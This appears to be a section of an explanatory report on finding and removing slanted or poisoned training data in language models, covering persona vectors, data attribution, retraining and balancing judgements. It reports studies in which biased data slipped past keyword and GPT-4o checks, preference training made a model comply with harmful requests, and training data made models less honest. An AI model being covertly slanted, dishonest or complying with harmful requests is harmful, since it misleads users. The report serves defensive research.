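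A dataset's average could easily hide a slant on one topic. If 80 hostile examples in 50,000 each score 5 units higher than normal, the average rises by only 0.008. Scoring each topic separately would help, but the developer would still need a vector for hostility and a reason to check the examples about that mayor.

It is not clear how long a vector stays useful. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, does not establish whether its findings about their traits would hold after fine-tuning or apply to other models.

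In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on datasets that had passed keyword and content checks but still gave models a preference. They averaged the model's internal activity over a dataset. Without training the model on that dataset, they then added a multiple of the average to its activity while it answered questions such as who its favourite leader was. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target.

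| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found nothing in any of the four datasets. The new method got the direction right for three targets but greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan. Training on normal data also made New York City almost disappear from the answers, so most of the drop in its mentions was not caused by the biased examples.

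The researchers tried a range of multiples and reported the "best result". If that means the highest rate, the method could never predict a fall in the rate. Every example in these datasets was biased, and the researchers left mixtures of biased and ordinary data for later work. A few dozen slanted examples among 52,000 would be a much harder test.

### Limiting the spread during training

A developer who wants a model to learn from a dataset without wider side effects could train only some of the layers through which the model processes text. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* found that training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice to new subjects, even when the model had learned it equally well on the original subject. Flattery spread as easily as before. Like LoRA, weight decay (a standard method that keeps weights small) barely changed how far unsafe advice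 spread at a given level of learning. It could reduce the spread only by weakening what the model learned on the original subject.

This would not protect the mayor, because the method limits how much a behaviour spreads to other subjects but leaves it unchanged for the original subject.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The developer can compare the model's answers before and after training. General ability tests can't replace this comparison. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), making 1% of the training data misaligned lowered a model's honesty by more than 20% (by 8% for Llama 3.1 8B), with no systematic decline in its capabilities.

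Comparing a model before and after training can also reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its data and intermediate versions. They gave real users' requests to the versions before and after preference training. For each request, they calculated the difference in internal activity between the new answer and the old one. They did the same for the preferred and rejected answers in the training pairs, then grouped the requests and pairs whose differences pointed the same way.

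Some groups were harmless, such as one in which the model had started putting titles in bold. In another, the trained model sometimes complied with harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, although the earlier version had refused them. The cause was a set of training pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. These pairs arose unintentionally, because GPT-4o had scored the answers and the highest-scoring one automatically became the preferred answer.

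### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

*Data attribution* means estimating which training examples caused a behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 training pairs with the cosine similarity

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{v_{\text{behaviour}}\cdot v_d}{\lVert v_{\text{behaviour}}\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

where $v_{\text{behaviour}}$ is the average difference between the new and old answers, and $v_d$ is the difference between the two answers in pair $d$. A score near 1 means that the pair pushes the model in the direction of the new behaviour. They then changed the data and repeated the preference training, which tests whether the highest-ranked pairs really caused it.

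| Change to the training pairs | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.7% |
| 30,000 highest-ranked pairs removed | 2.9% |
| 30,000 random pairs reversed | 5.0% |
| 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reversed | 1.7% |
| All pairs from four source models removed | 1.2% |

Reversing a pair, which means swapping its preferred and rejected answers, worked better than removing it, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 72.5% to 68.2%. Reversing random pairs lowered the score by about as much, presumably because many reversals reward the worse answer. In the last row, a variant of the ranking was used to find which of the 20 models that wrote the answers had contributed most to the problem, which is a good reason to record where each example came from.

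Ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an LLM judge. But the two more expensive methods worked better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. The study covers one behaviour in one model family, and only someone who has the data can retrain the model.

The gradient methods build on the product of gradients that explained why learning one text changes the prediction of another. *Influence functions* add a correction:

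$$\text{influence}=\nabla\text{loss}_{\text{example}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\text{loss}_{\text{behaviour}}$$

$H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and dividing by it emphasizes directions in which the weights can change without raising the loss much. Computing $H$ exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

In September 2026, Weckbecker and colleagues tested whether such methods can find the number sequences that pass on a liking for an animal. They used three methods on three models, with three animals for each. Removing the highest-ranked sequences worked well for Qwen2.5-3B with dogs, but less well with elephants. For OLMo 3, ranking whole sequences was almost useless except with dogs. Ranking single tokens was more reliable, but the researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences and concluded that a developer would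 have to validate the method in each new setting.

Openly slanted text should be easier to trace, since a search for the mayor's name finds most of the candidates. Deciding which of them to remove is harder. Published success rates may also be too optimistic. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that real datasets have no known right answer, so it planted bad examples and measured how well each method found them. Planted examples may be more alike than the ones a developer collects by accident, which could make them easier to find.

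Removal can also take away something useful. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset for teaching business skills that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a problem discovered only after the model's release. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new model was more honest but somewhat worse at resisting manipulation, and he thinks the missing training is the likely reason it got worse.

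### Training the bias out

A developer who can't find the biased examples, or can't retrain the model from scratch, can train it further on balanced ones. OpenAI's researchers suppressed emergent misalignment this way with a few hundred good examples. When models had learned in pretraining to favor one company over a rival, instruction tuning also removed most of that preference.

The sentiment experiments give only indirect evidence, because Yan and colleagues mixed balanced and slanted examples into a single training run. The pseudo-example illustration, with the values that fitted those results, gives a rough idea of the amount needed. After 260 slanted examples, the predicted negative-response rate with $b$ balanced ones is

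$$\frac{0.44\times260}{18+260+b}$$

Reaching 5% takes about 2,000 balanced examples, nearly eight for every slanted one, and reaching 1% takes about 11,000. The true numbers could be much lower, because the illustration ignores the order of the examples and the last ones probably affect the model more. A developer should also retest contrast topics afterwards, since training on many favorable answers about one mayor could make the model too favorable toward others.

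Developers can use persona vectors to suppress a trait without retraining the model. They subtract a multiple of the vector from the model's activity while it writes. The multiple has to be small. When Wang and colleagues added their averages too strongly, the model produced repetitive nonsense.

### Asking the model to be unbiased

The easiest defence is to tell the model to avoid bias. Yan and colleagues added this sentence to every request: "Please respond accurately to the given instruction, avoiding any potential bias." It had almost no effect on Alpaca's slanted sentiment. It reduced GPT-3.5's negative-response rate for Biden from 29% to 12%, but a clean GPT-3.5 was negative only 0.5% of the time.

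GPT-3.5 probably did better because it follows instructions better. Alpaca had also responded weakly when told outright to be negative. Newer models follow instructions better than either, so the instruction might help them more, but it can only work if the model treats its slant as bias. A model that has learned to mention a mayor's critics in every answer may treat mentioning them as part of answering accurately.

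### Who decides what is balanced?

Suppose 70 of 100 published articles about a mayor are critical. If he has been convicted of fraud, adding favourable articles until the two sides are equal makes the data less faithful to the facts. If his rival owns the local newspapers, leaving the articles as they are passes the rival's bias on to the model. The count is the same in both cases, so a developer needs to know why the coverage is critical to decide whether to rebalance it.

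Most defence studies measure success by whether the model returns to its earlier behaviour, but this does not avoid the choice. Ordinary Alpaca was never negative about Biden and was negative about Trump in 35.5% of its answers, and a defence that restored those figures exactly would count as perfect. Some readers would call the difference a bias, and others would say that the two men's records justify it.

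Equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents are hard to achieve, even when everyone agrees on that goal. Ceron and colleagues' classifiers missed more left-leaning test articles than right-leaning ones. Suppose a developer deleted left-leaning documents from OLMo 3's pretraining data until these classifiers labeled equal numbers left and right. If the classifiers miss the same shares in web text as in the test articles, and false positives are rare, left-leaning documents would still outnumber right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1.

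The TildeOpen team's data filtering mixed judgements about accuracy with judgements about viewpoint. Bergmanis and colleagues justify their blacklists by saying that Russian state media spread falsehoods, a claim others can check. They then added a topic filter in response to text with strong anti-Western and pro-Russian sentiment, and this filter removed documents by subject, whether or not they were true. A Latvian regulator, a Russian-speaking reader in Riga and a historian might each make these judgements differently.

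The TildeOpen team published its criteria, so people can at least argue about them. Outsiders can ask most commercial models about any politician, but they can't see which articles the developer removed or added. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open model family with the public data and intermediate versions that such an audit needs.
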